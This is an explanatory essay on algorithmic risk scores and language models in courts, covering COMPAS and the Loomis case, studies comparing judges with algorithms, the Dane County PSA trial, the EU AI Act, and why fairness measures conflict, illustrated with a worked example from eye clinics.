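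The justices answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could then correct a wrong entry, but not argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

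### Would an algorithm choose better than a judge?

Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because some outcomes are missing. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can know what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the record.

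Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, used differences between judges to get around much of this problem. The courts they studied assigned cases at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 in 100 and a strict one releases 70. The lenient judge's 90 probably include about 20 people whom the strict judge would have jailed, and their behavior suggests what the strict judge's prisoners would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

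The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest. In simulations, a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime, which here mainly meant missing a hearing, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could have cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

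The judges erred partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it applied their habits more consistently.

These gains are computer estimates, and they come from a more advanced algorithm than most courts use. In a later analysis of the same data, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Results improved when an algorithm took over the decisions where those mistakes occurred. If it took over every decision, the results were better or worse depending on how one weighed crime against jail.

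Laboratory studies are less informative. Dressel and Farid (2018) asked lay people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and they did relatively well compared with COMPAS. However, they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In later studies without that feedback, people were considerably less accurate. Dressel and Farid's descriptions also contained only relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find those facts among police reports, statements and arguments.

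The result may be due as much to COMPAS as to people, because a complicated tool can add little when a few facts contain most of the available information. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

### When the judge sees the score

In Dane County, researchers ran the first randomized field trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The judge saw the score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomly selected group of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial.

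| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge set a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| All cases with cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Randomization also helps with the unseen outcomes. Suppose that in each group, 20 defendants in 100 would miss a hearing if the judge released them on a signature bond. If 12 in 100 are released and miss a hearing when the PSA is withheld, but only 10 when it is shown, then the judge must have required cash bail from two more such people per 100 with the PSA. That difference is two whatever the true figure is, as long as the figure is the same for both groups, and randomization makes it the same on average. The team could therefore compare error rates with and without the PSA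 even though it could not measure either rate by itself.

It found no significant difference. The judge agreed with the PSA slightly more often after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes as without it. This would happen if the resulting changes to the judge's decisions were right about as often as they were wrong.

The PSA would also have done worse alone, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. For missed hearings, the data showed that the judge did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed hearing, and were inconclusive below that. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, in a single county, so they don't show that every algorithm would do worse than every judge.

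Judges have also been slow to follow risk scores in sentencing. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode it and that its influence declined over time. Discretion allowed judges to be more lenient than the tool recommended toward some offenders, depending on their age, job and marital status, but it also allowed racial prejudice, as judges gave Black offenders longer sentences.

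Judges can also improve on an algorithm by using their discretion. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed to use details missing from the score, and were less likely to release someone accused of violence against an adult. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though the address predicted little about their conduct.

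Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on scores, unlike the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. This may be because judges also meet the defendant and hear two lawyers argue. Or judges may ignore the score more often, which avoids automation bias but also loses the benefit of the score when it is right.

### Language models and the written judgment

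A language model can draft a whole judgment rather than supply a single number. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how consistent the lower court's decision was with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The real judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

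The law school's account leaves open whether this shows the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Sympathy for the defendant is a source of error if the question is only what the law says. But judges sometimes have to notice that a rule is producing a cruel result, and a model that always follows precedent would apply the rule anyway. One simulated case can't show whether the judges were making a mistake or responding to a cruel result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner himself argued in a 2026 lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

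A much larger trial has since tested a language model as an assistant. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes JudgeGPT, which searches about 129,000 rulings and laws and answers a judge's questions with citations. The trial covered 1,559 judges, around half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 courts. Districts with trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, so faster work could help many people. But the number of resolved cases doesn't show how many of them the judges decided correctly.

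Rules on AI in US federal courts can vary by judge. In a survey of federal judges, a third of respondents permitted or encouraged its use in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that nearly one in four used AI tools daily or weekly. Of the 502 judges sampled, 112 responded, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026), so keen users or firm opponents may be overrepresented.

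Courts have some reason for caution. According to PYMNTS, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

Across the EU, the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Such systems will therefore be subject to the Act's human oversight duties once those duties take effect. *Recital 61* (2024) adds that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." A recital explains a law's purpose but does not impose a duty. The same recital exempts purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments.

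Many court tools fall between legal research and deciding a case. The European Commission advises that a system is high-risk if it uses similar past cases to suggest text for the final decision. A tool that only does preparatory work may be exempt, but a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless if their combined output could influence the result. This approach is stricter than the FDA's exemption for clinical software whose advice a doctor can check.

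### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the analysis found COMPAS far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Such a dispute can partly persist even when both sides agree on the numbers, because a score can be fair by one definition and unfair by another.

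Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 300. Half of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 105 | 63 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 70 | 42 |
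| False-alarm rate | 70 of 150, or 47% | 42 of 210, or 20% |

In both groups, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending. But among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, S the sensitivity, V the positive predictive value and F the false-alarm rate. For each person in the group, the tool produces pS correct flags. Each correct flag comes with (1 − V) ÷ V false ones, and the false flags fall on the 1 − p who do not reoffend, so

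F = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × S × [(1 − V) ÷ V]

If a tool flags 70% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend, then it wrongly flags 46.7% of non-reoffenders in a group where half reoffend and 20% in a group where 30% do. When two groups reoffend at different rates, any tool that catches some reoffenders and wrongly flags some other people must differ between the groups on at least one of these three measures.

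A court could make the false-alarm rates equal, but only by accepting a trade-off. It could bring group A's rate down to 20% with the same tool by discarding four out of every seven flags in that group at random. A flag would still mean a 60% risk, but the court would miss 105 of the 150 people who reoffend instead of 45. Fewer people in group A would be jailed needlessly, but more people would become victims of crime, possibly in the same neighborhoods, and the formula can't determine which harm is worse.

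The figures for reoffending may be unfair. Researchers usually count new arrests or convictions, and police find more crime where they look harder. If officers patrol group A's streets more heavily, some of the gap between 50% and 30% reflects policing rather than behavior, and some of the tool's flags count as correct only because the person was more likely to be caught.

#### The same gap between two eye clinics

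The formula applies to any test. Suppose clinic A sees mostly people with poor sight, and half of its patients have a visually significant cataract. Clinic B sees a broader public, and 30% of its patients have one. A program with the same sensitivity and predictive value as before would needlessly refer 47% of the people without such a cataract at clinic A and 20% at clinic B.

This gap alone does not seem unjust. The patients came for help with their sight, and the program applies the same standard at both clinics. A needless referral means a wasted trip, which the patient can refuse to make. In court, a false alarm can take away a defendant's freedom in order to protect other people.

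It could become unjust if clinic A's patients were poorer and lost a day's wages travelling to the hospital. But that would be a reason to pay for their transport or retest their vision before they travel, rather than to leave more of their cataracts undetected. A difference in sensitivity would usually justify a stronger complaint. If the program missed twice as many cataracts in one ethnic group because its developers had few photographs of those patients, that group would get worse care from a service meant to treat everyone alike.

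### Whose outcomes nobody sees

Courts and clinics learn about only some of their mistakes. A court learns how released defendants behave, but never what the people it jailed would have done. An eye clinic has the opposite problem, since it learns whether its referrals were right but may never hear again from the patients it sends home.

Judges may read in the newspaper about someone they released who then hurt another person, but they don't see their mistake when they jail someone harmless. This gives them a reason to jail too many people, though the judge in Dane County was still more lenient than the PSA's recommendations.

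A clinic can estimate fairly cheaply how many cataracts it misses by auditing a random sample of the people it clears. Researchers can randomly assign willing patients to surgery or watchful waiting, as in the trial of people with a low predicted chance of benefit. A court can't release a random sample of the people it considers most dangerous without putting the public at risk, and it can't ask potential victims for their consent. It must rely on indirect methods, such as comparing lenient and strict judges. A court should therefore demand more evidence before it trusts a claim that an algorithm is accurate, but that evidence will be harder to get.

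### Consent, blame and the right to an answer

Loomis objected that his COMPAS score was based on what similar people had done. Every medical forecast is also based on other people. When a surgeon tells the night driver that she has a 30% chance of benefit, the figure comes from other patients' operations. But she can decide whether 30% is enough for her or ask a second surgeon, while Loomis could not decline prison or choose another judge. People have a stronger claim to have someone consider what makes their case unusual when the decision is imposed on them.

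Sentencing also has purposes that a forecast doesn't address. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists its purposes as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public. A judge sentencing someone for stealing a car has to ask how much punishment the theft deserves, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the thief will steal again, even if a program could predict that with certainty.

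Judges consider what a defendant deserves when they sentence him, but doctors don't have to consider whether a patient deserves treatment. Bail is closer to medicine, because the defendant has not been convicted and the main question is what will happen if he goes free. A forecast is therefore more useful at a bail hearing than at sentencing. But the defendant is still legally innocent, and he may lose his job if he is jailed before trial.

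Courts also have a stricter duty to give reasons. A judge must explain a sentence so that the defendant can dispute it and a higher court can review it. A patient can refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, but a defendant can't refuse a high score from a secret formula or show where the formula went wrong.

This is a better argument against secret software than against software in general. The result of a tool that adds up published points is easier to explain precisely than a judge's bad feeling about the defendant. But if the defendant missed an earlier hearing because he was in hospital, a judge can take that into account, while a tool that uses only the number of missed hearings can't. A court that let software decide would at least need a person who could hear such explanations and change the result.

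Finally, a clinician is supposed to act in the patient's interest, while a judge has to weigh the defendant's interest against everyone else's. This contrast is weaker where health services ration care. A health board that sets a minimum wait, or an insurer that refuses to pay, puts one person at a disadvantage for the sake of others. Such decisions are more like court rulings than consultations, and patients have a similar claim to be given reasons and to appeal.

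### If the predictions became much better

More accurate predictions would weaken some of the reasons for a human decision. If a program predicted missed hearings far better than judges do, skill at forecasting would no longer be a reason to need a judge. The same is true of a clinician who checks a program's readings of photographs but makes more mistakes than the program. This could happen soon for some clinical tasks, because the programs are already accurate and an audit can confirm it, but the courts' current tools are far from accurate enough.

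The fairness conflict would shrink too. As V approaches 1 in the formula, the false-alarm rate approaches zero in every group, no matter what share of the group reoffends. Bias in the arrest records would remain, since a program could predict perfectly who will be arrested and still be unfair to people the police watch more closely.

Even with better forecasts, a court would still have to decide how much punishment a crime deserves, and the defendant would still have a right to an answer. Someone would also still have to decide whether the night driver's glare justifies an operation, but she can do that herself, so a clinician who is no longer needed for the forecast can leave the choice to her. A defendant can't choose his own sentence, so someone with public authority still has to choose it.

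A court could still let an accurate program release low-risk defendants automatically but require a hearing before anyone goes to jail, much as a clinic might let a program refer patients but not send them home. The defendants released would have little to complain about. The risk would fall on anyone harmed by a wrongly released defendant, who would have had no say in the arrangement.
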